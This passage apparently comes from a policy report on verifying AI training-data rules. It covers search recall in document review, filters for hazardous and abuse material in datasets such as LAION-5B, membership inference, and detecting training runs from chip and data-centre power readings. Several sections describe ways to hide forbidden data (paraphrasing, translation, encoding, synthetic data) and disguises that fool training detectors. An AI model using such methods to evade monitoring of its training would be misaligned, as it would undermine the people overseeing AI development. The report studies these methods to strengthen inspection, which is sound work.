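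| Request | Manual readers | Recall, with software | Recall, manual | Precision, with software | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| 202 | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| 203 | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| 204 | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| 207 | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
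| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The software's advantage in precision is clear, but its advantage in recall comes from two requests, and the manual readers did better on two others. The scoring also favoured the teams somewhat, because a senior lawyer reviewed only the judgements that a team appealed, and a team had little reason to appeal one that helped it. But the trial shows that people who look at every document can miss three-quarters of the relevant ones.

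More human involvement does not always help. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) discusses a later competition in which a fully automatic search scored 0.71 on a measure taken where precision and recall are equal. Two teams that added human judgement scored 0.67 and 0.51, although other differences between the methods may explain part of the gap. The software can also be very simple. In *Can AI be Easy?*, Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) wrote a 30-line text classifier that matched the recall of an established tool on three of four collections of research papers, using about a third as many labelled examples. On the fourth, it stopped improving at a lower recall.

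### Language models as reviewers

Language models have made exhaustive review affordable enough to test again. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported a trial on 45,004 documents from the archive of the American opioid litigation. A generative AI tool that applied written instructions to every document had 88 per cent recall, compared with 64 per cent for an older machine-learning tool. Both were judged against an expert's review of a random sample of 1,000 documents, 73 of which the expert found relevant.

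Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the two tools had performed different tasks. Junior lawyers had checked the older tool's selections, and only the documents they also marked relevant counted, but nobody had checked the AI tool's selections. The junior lawyers rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so any search that relied on their approval would have had a recall of at most 66 per cent.

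When Cormack and Grossman applied the same check to the AI tool, its recall fell to 59.5 per cent. Without the check, recall was 97 per cent for the older tool and 88 per cent for the AI tool. But the older tool had selected 34,409 documents, while the AI tool's published precision implies it selected only about 10,000. Cormack and Grossman also trained a classifier of their own design on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. It roughly matched the AI tool and took eight seconds on ordinary hardware once the text had been converted to numbers.

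Cormack and Grossman are not neutral, because they developed the methods that did well in their reanalysis, but the 34 per cent figure does not depend on their software. An inspector who has people check flagged documents removes false alarms but can also discard a third of the real violations.

It is also unclear whose judgements were right. The expert and the junior lawyers agreed on only 32 per cent of the documents that either had marked relevant. The AI tool on its stricter setting had a 42 per cent overlap with the expert. In an earlier study, an archivist judged the same documents twice, and the two sets of judgements overlapped by 60 to 81 per cent, depending on the question. For 95 per cent recall to be meaningful, a rule on training data would have to be much clearer than "relevant to this lawsuit".

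Clear rules may explain why language models did so well in *Better Bill GPT* (2025), a trial on checking the lines of legal invoices. The best models had an F-score of 81 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the best group of human reviewers, and cost 99.97 per cent less. (The F-score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are.)

The results were much worse in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), where the task was to select research papers for a review of a difficult subject. The arrangement with the highest recall found 83.9 per cent of the 316 eligible papers, but it kept 56.7 per cent of all the records for people to read. A random selection of the same size would have found about 56.7 per cent of the eligible papers, so the model's advantage was small for the amount of reading that remained.

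### Filters for AI training data

AI developers already search their training data for material they want to leave out, which is close to what an inspector enforcing a data rule would do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched about 500 million documents (550 billion tokens) for text that could help someone make biological weapons, removed it, and trained models on the rest.

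The first stage used a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. Documents containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main dataset, could go on to the second stage, a classifier. This was a small language model trained on 198,000 labelled documents. It processed long documents in pieces and flagged the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold.

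In tests, the keyword list had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 to 58 per cent. That recall is far higher than Yan's or Zhang's, but the test was easier. Its scientific papers came from the same collection as the papers that had supplied the list's terms. O'Brien and colleagues took its ordinary web pages from those the keyword list had already flagged, so a dangerous web page that used other words could not have been in the test.

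The finished models provide indirect evidence of how well the filter worked. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that nobody could answer from the options alone, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 43 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Models trained on filtered data scored 34 to 35 per cent, so filtering removed about half of the knowledge that the test detected. The scores do not show whether the other half came from documents that the filter missed or from ordinary biology.

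Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared several classifiers for finding information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They had no labelled documents, so they asked language models to write some. A large language model with written instructions had an F-score of 0.96 on these documents, and a much smaller model trained on examples had 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used the small one, and also tried having the large one check what the small one flagged.

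The ranking did not hold on real data. Filtering with the small model alone cut the finished model's score on weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, about a third of its margin over guessing. With the large model as a second check, the score rose slightly instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the ones the language models had written. Adding a list of dangerous names, the method that needed the least compute, made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the documents containing them. The researchers read some of the flagged documents and confirmed that they were harmful, which is evidence of the filter's precision but does not show how many harmful documents it missed.

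The same doubt applies to a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, because the test conversations were all synthetic too. Anthropic found that it caught almost 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

Developers can also tolerate more false alarms than inspectors can. A developer loses very little by removing a harmless document, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. An inspector who flags 8 per cent of a dataset must still check which of those documents broke the rule.

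### Two stages in a row

O'Brien and colleagues put the keyword list first because it takes very little compute. It removes the need to run the classifier on more than 90 per cent of the documents. The disadvantage is that documents the keywords miss never reach the classifier.

Suppose a keyword screen has 70 per cent recall, and the classifier after it finds 95 per cent of the violations it receives. Together they find 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5 per cent, of all violations. Out of 1,000 violations, the screen misses 300 and the classifier misses another 35. Improving the second stage can recover only those 35, so even a perfect second stage would raise the total only to 70 per cent. To find 90 per cent of violations with this classifier, the inspector would need a screen with almost 95 per cent recall.

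The multiplication is exact only if the classifier's 95 per cent applies to the violations that passed the screen. If the figure instead applies to all violations, the combined recall could be anywhere from 65 to 70 per cent, depending on how many of the classifier's misses the keywords catch.

In Yan's study, a word search with 66 per cent recall selected lines, and a language model then recognised 67 per cent of the security rules among them. The two stages together therefore found about 45 per cent of the rules. Someone who saw only the language model's figure would think the whole process had found two-thirds.

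The order of the stages matters less than how the inspector combines their results. If the inspector runs the classifier on the whole collection and adds whatever the keyword search finds, recall is at least the classifier's 95 per cent, and would be 98.5 per cent if the two methods' misses were independent. This takes more computation because the classifier has to process every document.

### Trading precision for recall

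Zhang's results show how much a lower threshold can reduce precision. The classifier that made the final selection from the screened sentences had two settings. The strict setting had 90 per cent precision and 58.5 per cent recall. The looser one had 81 per cent for both. Zhang chose the settings on the same 400 sentences used to measure them, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

The looser setting raises recall by 23 percentage points and lowers precision by only 9, but the small fall in precision understates the increase in false alarms because more than half of the test sentences were real cases. Among the innocent sentences, the false-alarm rate rose from about 8 to 23 per cent. If the same recall and false-alarm rates held for a billion documents with 1,000 violations, the strict setting would find 585 violations and raise 78 million false alarms. The looser setting would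 find 813 and raise 226 million, or about 650,000 more false alarms for each additional violation found. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because Zhang's innocent sentences had already passed one screen and so were harder to classify than typical documents.

Any classifier can reach 100 per cent recall if its threshold is low enough to flag everything. The older tool in the Redgrave trial found 97 per cent of the relevant documents, but it selected 76 per cent of the collection to do so. O'Brien and colleagues set a threshold of 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which flagged about 5 per cent of the more specialised data they used late in training.

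A conventional classifier ranks all the documents, so the inspector can choose to stop at any point. The generative AI tool in the Redgrave trial sorted documents into a few categories instead. Cormack and Grossman found that this left only two usable settings and that neither could reach 100 per cent recall.

### Disguised documents

None of these trials included an operator who was trying to hide documents from the search. People in the 1985 lawsuit avoided the word "accident" without knowing that anyone would search for it, and an operator who expects an inspection could do much more to keep documents from being found.

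Paraphrasing easily defeats keyword lists and fingerprints, since a language model can rewrite millions of documents. Similarity search and classifiers should work better, but only against the kinds of rewriting they can recognise. O'Brien and colleagues worried that their classifier would learn to recognise only scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite the papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and trained the classifier on those as well. A classifier trained this way may still miss the same material in a novel or a chat log.

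An operator can also disguise code by renaming the variables, reordering the functions or converting the program to another programming language. Some tools compare the structure of programs instead of their wording, so they can still match a program after its variables are renamed, but usually not after it is converted to another language.

Translating the data into another human language makes an English keyword list useless. Many embedding models place a sentence and its translation close together, so similarity search may still work, though less well for languages with little training data. The main dataset in *Deep Ignorance* was in English, so its results do not show how well such a filter would work in Chinese or Russian. An inspector could have a model translate everything first, but that takes more compute than having it read the dataset once.

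An operator could also hide text more crudely, by compressing or encrypting files or by storing it in a code such as Base64, which makes it look like random letters. Inspectors can reverse the common codes and demand an explanation for anything they cannot read. They should also search the data in the form fed to the model, since a model learns much less easily from scrambled text. That form is usually a series of token numbers, so inspectors need the operator's table for turning them back into words.

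Synthetic data, meaning text that an AI model has written for training, may be the hardest case. An operator can have one model explain a forbidden subject in a million different ways and train another model on the results, which leaves no original text for a fingerprint to match. A classifier or a reader may still recognise the subject. But if the rule instead forbids training on a particular model's outputs, the text may contain no sign of its source, and that model's records would be better evidence.

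### The price of reading everything

The web documents in *Deep Ignorance* averaged about 1,200 tokens, so a 15-trillion-token dataset would contain roughly 12 billion documents. Reading them at one a minute would take about 100,000 working years.

At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a small language model with 8 billion parameters would need 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to process 15 trillion tokens of training data. That is about 4 per cent of the computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the same data. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, it would take 167,000 chip-hours, or 17 hours on 10,000 chips. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, this would cost about $500,000. Buying the service instead, at an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, would cost an inspector $1.5 million.

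Both estimates leave out some costs. The model has to process the inspector's instructions along with each document. Instructions 600 tokens long would raise the cost by half, unless the system can process them once and reuse the result. Chips may also run far below the assumed speed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier's calculations averaged only about a fiftieth of the assumed speed per chip, partly because that time included the keyword search, which uses ordinary processors. An equally inefficient exhaustive review would cost about $25 million.

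The computation required also rises in proportion to the size of the model that reads the data. A model as large as the one the operator trained would need a third as much computation as the training run. Chen and colleagues rejected their large model for this reason, although it might not have performed better on real data.

Most operators would refuse to let a whole training dataset leave the building, so the inspector might have to run the reading model on the operator's chips. The inspector would then need some assurance that the operator had not tampered with the model.

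Fine-tuning data is much cheaper to read in full. A dataset of 100 million tokens would cost $10 to read at the same price, or $500 with a model 50 times as expensive. An inspector with a dataset of that size has no reason to screen it by keyword first and miss 30 per cent of the violations.

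## Case reports: searches of real training datasets and finished models

Researchers could estimate recall in the comparative trials because experts had labelled at least a sample of the documents, but nobody has labelled the violations in a real training dataset. The best-documented search of such a dataset concerns LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion links to captioned web images, assembled by the German non-profit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute.

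### The search of LAION-5B

People had suspected for some time that the dataset contained child sexual abuse material. *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (404 Media, 2023) says that a user reported a suspicious entry in August 2022 and that a LAION engineer replied seven months later, when the link was already dead. An ethics researcher at Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and had found none. Thiel's first sample, which followed an outside tip, also produced no matches.

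Those failures showed very little. Thiel's team eventually confirmed about one entry in 5.8 million. At that prevalence, a random sample would need about 17 million images to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such entry.

Hendrix's interview with Thiel, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), describes how the researchers started with the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe. They sent the links in these entries to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The fingerprints are perceptual, which means they still match after small changes such as resizing. The service accepted about five links a second by default, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. Thiel's team could not legally view the matches, so they passed them to the Canadian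 Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can legally do so and could discard false matches.

The researchers then used the dataset's image embeddings to retrieve the entries most similar to each confirmed image, which gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. They ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, on images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre. This was the only step that could identify an image missing from every list. They also compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which can identify an image even after its link has died.

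MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA matched 27 images in one segment of the dataset. The search for similar images produced 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, about three times as many as in the first step, although only 43 were distinct images. It could not check the 819 candidates that had gone offline, which would include about 37 more matches at the same rate.

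Across the whole dataset, the team identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

### How many it missed

In his report, Thiel called the count "a significant undercount". The lists of known images are incomplete, and LAION's safety ratings, which the team used to choose where to start searching, are not very accurate. About 30 per cent of the links the team checked were dead, and Thiel expected the share to be higher for abuse images because websites remove them. A developer who had downloaded the images earlier could still have trained on them. Thiel told Hendrix that the true total was at least 30 per cent higher than his count, and that his gut feeling was that it was two to five times as high.

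LAION disagreed. It withdrew the dataset when the report came out, and spent the next eight months comparing exact fingerprints of the images, which it had computed in early 2023, with lists from three sources. LAION (2024) reported these results:

| Source of the list | Fingerprints supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
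| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential abuse material known to its partner organisations, and said this figure refuted claims of "many thousands". LAION did not open any of the links, and estimated that more than half were dead. The comparison could find only exact copies of images already on a list, so the bound does not cover altered copies or images that the organisations had never seen.

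The table also shows how much a fingerprint search depends on its list. An inspector with only the British foundation's 2.2 million fingerprints would have found 18 links, less than 1 per cent of the combined total. With only the Canadian list, the inspector would have found about half.

The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of the total, using the method ecologists use to count fish. The Canadian list and Thiel's have a little over 600 links in common, which implies a total of about 3,100 suspected links. That is probably too low, because the method assumes that the two lists are independent, and Thiel had relied on the Canadian centre for confirmation. The estimate also counts matches that nobody has checked individually. The evidence supports a total in the low thousands for material that child-protection groups already knew about, but provides almost no information about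 how much other material there was.

### Cleaning the dataset

Removing the links made them easier to find, because many people had copies of the old dataset and anyone could compare it with a cleaned version to get a list of links to abuse images. Thiel came to think that the dataset needed substantial changes beyond removing the links.

LAION dealt with this by deleting far more entries than it needed to. It released the new dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 in two versions. For the first, LAION removed the 2,236 links and every entry that had both an unsafe rating above 0.95 and suspicious words in its caption, about 65 million entries in total. For the second, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 to exclude most pornography, which raised the number removed to 176 million. Someone who compares the first version with the original therefore finds about 29,000 other links for each one that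 matched a list.

LAION chose a cutoff of 0.95 because nearly all the matches had ratings above 0.99. That pattern partly reflects where Thiel had looked, but it is probably real, because the comparison with the Canadian and British lists covered every entry.

LAION had filtered the original dataset too, using an image model and keywords. Thiel said some of the keywords were legal concepts that such a model does not recognise, and that a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove all the known material before release. LAION now recommends fingerprint lists to anyone who builds a dataset from the web, and concedes that filters alone are not reliable enough. The new release does not change models that developers had already trained on the old one.

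### Amazon's million reports

In 2025, Amazon sent NCMEC more than a million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material in data it had gathered for AI training. Almost all of the reports were wrong, and the public did not find out for more than a year.

In July 2025, the *New York Times* first reported that Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports made to NCMEC in the first half of the year. The newspaper described a flood of AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, blamed the reporting form for this impression. The form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for AI-generated images, for users' requests to a chatbot, and for real photographs in training data.

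A Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), gave the explanation in January 2026. Amazon had compared its training data with fingerprints of known abuse images and removed any matches before training. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. A spokesperson said the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" and expected a high percentage of false positives, but gave no figure.

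Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, in an April letter that its scan had flagged 1,098,047 items. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 as abuse material, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. The scan's precision was therefore 0.4 per cent, and the total reported in the news in January was about 250 times too high.

This is what theory predicts for a rare violation. Amazon says in its transparency report for 2025 that it scanned "billions" of items. If that means two billion, the false-alarm rate was about 0.05 per cent, which would be excellent in most laboratory tests. But a loose threshold also flags images that merely resemble a listed one, and billions of images include many of those. Reviewers could feasibly remove the false alarms by checking every flagged item, which at ten seconds an image would take about 3,000 hours, or a year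 and a half of full-time work for one person.

NCMEC was roughly like an inspector who depends on an operator's reports, and it could not have discovered the error. It told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained neither the image nor its fingerprint, and that it had learned of the false positives only a week before. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), none of the 1.1 million reports gave the police anything to act on.

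Amazon's explanation for this changed. It told Engadget, in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it lacked the data for an actionable report because the material came from third parties. By April it had identified web addresses for confirmed images, "where available", and given them to NCMEC, so at least some of the information existed or could be reconstructed. NCMEC says an Amazon representative had told it that the systems were designed not to keep information about the underlying content. To trace a prohibited item to its source, an inspector would have to require operators, before they collect the data, to keep records of where it came from.

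Outside pressure improved Amazon's reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) says that Amazon now has people review matches before reporting them and includes the file and its web address in its reports.

The corrected figure still relies on Amazon's own review. It also doesn't indicate the scan's recall, because the scan looked for known images and Amazon's account includes no sample of the items it did not flag.

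### What other developers have disclosed

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported possible abuse material in their training data. Meta said it searches for such material but did not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it also searches and has reported none from its training data. An outsider cannot tell whether a low number of reports means clean data or a weak search without knowing how much data the company scanned and which list it checked the data against.

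The number of reports is uncertain. In January an NCMEC official described the reports from companies other than Amazon as "a handful", but the figures NCMEC gave the Senate in March list more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data, separately from Amazon's 1.1 million. Another 133,000 reports mentioned generative AI but not how it was involved.

Outsiders have made discoveries only in datasets they could obtain. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, reported abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset that researchers download to build nudity detection tools. Thiel told Hendrix that he could do his search only because LAION had published its dataset, and that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Openness therefore made LAION look worse than developers who had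 published nothing. An inspector without the power to demand datasets would mostly catch the most transparent developers.

### Testing a model without its data

If an operator refuses to hand over a dataset or has deleted it, an inspector may still be able to test the finished model. Membership inference looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. For example, if the model predicts the text unusually well, that may suggest the text was in its training data.

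A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The inspector feeds it the text and notes the probability it gave to each token that came next. The usual score is the loss, the average of −ln(probability) over the text. If the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 10 per cent, the loss is about 2.3, and if it gives 50 per cent, the loss is about 0.7. Training reduces the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text.

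Some texts, such as standard software licences, have a low loss because they are easy to predict. The inspector therefore needs a comparison group of similar texts that the model cannot have seen. Researchers commonly report how often a test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to have been in the training data than a randomly chosen comparison text. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and a perfect test gives 100.

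Finding a fair comparison group is the hardest part. Texts written after the model's training data ends were certainly not in that data, but they also mention newer products and events, which can make them less predictable for reasons unrelated to membership.

### The O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained its models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of programming manuals. Most of the text in these books is behind a paywall. Co-author Tim O'Reilly founded the company, so he has a conflict of interest.

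The researchers used a quiz called DE-COP, which requires only the model's answers, not its probabilities. The model has to pick the original paragraph from four versions. The other three are paraphrases, written in this case by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers asked about each paragraph 24 times, once for every possible order, so that a preference for, say, the first option wouldn't affect the result. They averaged the scores for each book, then compared books published before the model's training data ended with later ones. The table shows how well the quiz separated the two groups.

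| Model | Free previews | Paywalled text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 82% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 55% | 56% |

The 82 per cent is good evidence that GPT-4o had seen at least some of the paywalled text. It is much weaker evidence about any single book, because a later book would still look more familiar than an earlier one almost a fifth of the time. The comparison group was also small, as only 18 per cent of the paragraphs in the GPT-4o test came from later books.

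Rosenblat and colleagues try to rule out changes in language over time by pointing to GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ends at the same date as GPT-4o's. They argue that if newer vocabulary caused the difference, it should appear in the smaller model too. This helps, but a small model may also be less sensitive to such changes, and they acknowledge that Mini's score may be low because it memorizes less text. If OpenAI trained both models on the same books, the test failed to detect them in Mini, and an operator could pass such an inspection by submitting a small model.

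The score also doesn't show how the text reached OpenAI. The researchers consider LibGen, a pirate library that had all the books, a possible source. They also mention that users may have pasted excerpts into their questions. These two cases would be very different under a rule against training on pirated books.

### How reliable the detectors are

AI developers have a similar problem with benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's ability. If the questions leak into the training data (contamination), the model's score no longer measures ability. Membership inference is one way to look for such leaks. Rosenblat and colleagues warn that it has limited power against small models, more advanced models, and some models trained further after the main run. Its results are therefore weak grounds for accusing or clearing an operator, though they might justify a demand to see the data.

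The methods do much better when the suspect text was used for fine-tuning. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 2, an older open model, on Wikipedia articles. Five standard detectors then distinguished those articles from others 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning comes last and uses little text, so the model probably retains that text better. Membership inference may therefore be most useful for small fine-tuning runs on forbidden data.

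Rewriting the data before training weakens all these tests, because the model becomes familiar with the new wording instead of the original.

Li and colleagues propose Synthesis Data Reversion, in which the inspector tries to imitate the rewriting. A second AI model rewrites opening sentences from the protected texts in 23 styles, such as news, song lyrics or instructions. The suspect model continues each opening, and the inspector keeps the five styles that the suspect model continues most confidently. The second model then rewrites the protected texts and a comparison group in each of those styles, and the inspector picks the style in which an ordinary detector best separates the two groups. Finally, the inspector refines the rewriting instructions by comparing the rewritten texts with the suspect model's own continuations. In tests on three families of open models, including Llama 2, the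 method consistently improved the standard detectors.

An inspector using this method would need to run the final test on new texts that were not used in the search. Searching through many styles for the one that best separates two groups of texts will produce some separation by luck, even if the model was trained on neither group. The method also requires the suspect model's token probabilities, so the inspector would need a right of access to them in case the operator does not offer them to customers.

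## Laboratory experiments: recognising training from power and chip readings

Membership inference can begin only when a model is finished, and by then the operator may already have used it. An inspector who monitors the chips could notice a prohibited run while it is under way. Four experiments in 2026 tested whether software can recognise training from a chip's power draw and other physical readings. Three used real hardware, with at most eight chips at a time, and the fourth simulated a whole data centre.

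### Physical signs of training

Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can shift this energy use in time but cannot avoid it without giving up the weight updates. Busy inference can still look like training. They ran 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip, and in 35 per cent of them the number of calculations per byte of memory traffic was in the same range as in training. Averages are therefore weak evidence, and all four experiments rely mainly on how the readings change over time.

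Each training step ends with the optimizer update, a brief adjustment of the model's weights. The chip has to read and rewrite a huge number of weights but does very little calculation on each, so memory speed limits it and its power draw dips. In the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, this dip distinguished training more clearly than any other feature.

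Large runs also have a regular rhythm, because thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange corrections, and then calculate again. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA published readings from real runs in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can fall close to its idle level during the exchange. In the engineers' recordings, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of power supply, gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips whose draw might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

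These swings are large enough to show up on the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, the utility that serves much of northern Virginia's data-centre district. The measurements included a swing of about 0.4 cycles per second, which at first looked like grid instability but came from the computers' work cycle. This is field evidence that the rhythm can be measured far from the chips, at least when nobody is trying to hide it.

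### Nine readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used readings that NVIDIA chips already report. Once a second, they recorded how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The software reduced each 30-second window to 166 numbers, such as averages and measures of repetition, and 400 decision trees voted on whether the window showed training.

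The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, and almost as often with only five seconds of readings. It also classified undisguised work on chip models missing from its training data with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy, but only when it had been trained on examples from the eight other models. A classifier trained on a single consumer graphics card was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

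The researchers then played both sides for five rounds, inventing disguises for training and retraining the classifier to recognise them. A classifier that had seen no disguises caught some of them every time and missed one completely. Once it had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. An inspector will not have examples of everything an operator might try, so the more useful test withheld one of the 20 families of disguise at a time. Average accuracy on the withheld family was 95.2 per cent when the operator had no access to the classifier, and 92.2 per cent when the average included disguises designed with knowledge of its workings. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote this average as 98.2 per cent, which is the accuracy over the whole collection.)

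Two families of disguise were designed with knowledge of the classifier. After training on all the other disguises, the classifier caught 87 per cent of one family and 43 per cent of the other. Before that last round of retraining, such disguises had escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. An inspector therefore has good reason to keep the classifier secret. If it leaks, retraining helps only if the inspector somehow obtains examples of the disguises the operator has designed with it.

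Detection was much better for disguised runs spread over several chips, at 99.6 per cent or more. This is encouraging because any run near a legal threshold needs many chips. But the largest test used eight chips in one machine, while frontier runs link thousands of machines with different networking equipment. All the disguises used standard AI software, so the result might not hold against an operator who writes low-level code for the chips.

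One side experiment supports adding an outside meter. For 49 workloads, the researchers also measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the parts of the computer other than the graphics chip drew 68 to 80 watts. During four kinds of disguised work, they drew 180 to 230 watts because the disguises kept the main processor busy. The graphics chip's own readings do not include that extra power.

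### A probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside the chip, using a coil clamped around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, to record the changing current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 open models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI computation. A classifier sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55 per cent for labelling everything as training.

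The researchers did not need to record this fast. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they kept only one reading in 256, because nearly all the useful variation is below 20,000 cycles per second. A slower probe is cheaper and produces far less data.

They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. They then added a rule that looks for the dip in power during the optimizer update, which raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98 per cent. This is little evidence that the rule would detect a new disguise, since they wrote it after seeing this one. They also tuned the rule to raise no false alarms on the recordings they already had, but it raised some on recordings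 they had kept separate.

The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. At the upper end, a month's training would take more than three months, which would give the inspector much longer to find it.

The laboratory conditions made classification easier in some ways. Each recording contained only one kind of work, and every training recording included at least one complete optimizer update. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, whereas a real service also spends much of its time generating answers.

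### The rhythm of a whole data centre

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on the building's supply would be enough. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated the power draw. For training, they adapted a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) built for *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, a study of grid stability. In the model, chips spend 55 to 80 per cent of each training step calculating. For inference, they built their own model, based on how inference services schedule work.

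The rhythm of a real training run drifts, which makes it harder to find than a steady one. Each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and overheating or a congested network can slow the whole run for hours. When a simulated rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second, the detection rate of a test for a fixed frequency fell from 98 to 23 per cent.

The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar. The software cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then searches for the best path through the frames, scoring each path as follows:

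score = average of [ln(strength ÷ typical strength in that frame) − frequency steps moved since the last frame]

A rhythm 7.4 times as strong as the typical frequency adds 2 to the score, because ln(7.4) is about 2. If it moves one step (a sixteenth of a cycle per second) between frames, it loses 1 and averages 1, just above the alarm threshold of about 0.91. Inference has no persistent rhythm, so the best path through its random fluctuations usually scores lower.

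With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute windows, the software found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, however much the rhythm drifted. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When each reading was averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32 per cent. Choukse and colleagues write that utilities typically compare planned and actual use over 5 to 15 minutes, so data at that resolution would be useless for this method.

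The researchers tried eight disguises at a total of 46 settings, and the software caught at least 95 per cent of windows at 43 of those settings. A variant of the most successful disguise then hid 73 per cent of windows. It did not slow the chips, but it made learning less efficient. In a trial with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93 per cent more computation to train the model equally well. If that held for large models, a 29-day run would take 56 days.

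### Adding up evidence over a day

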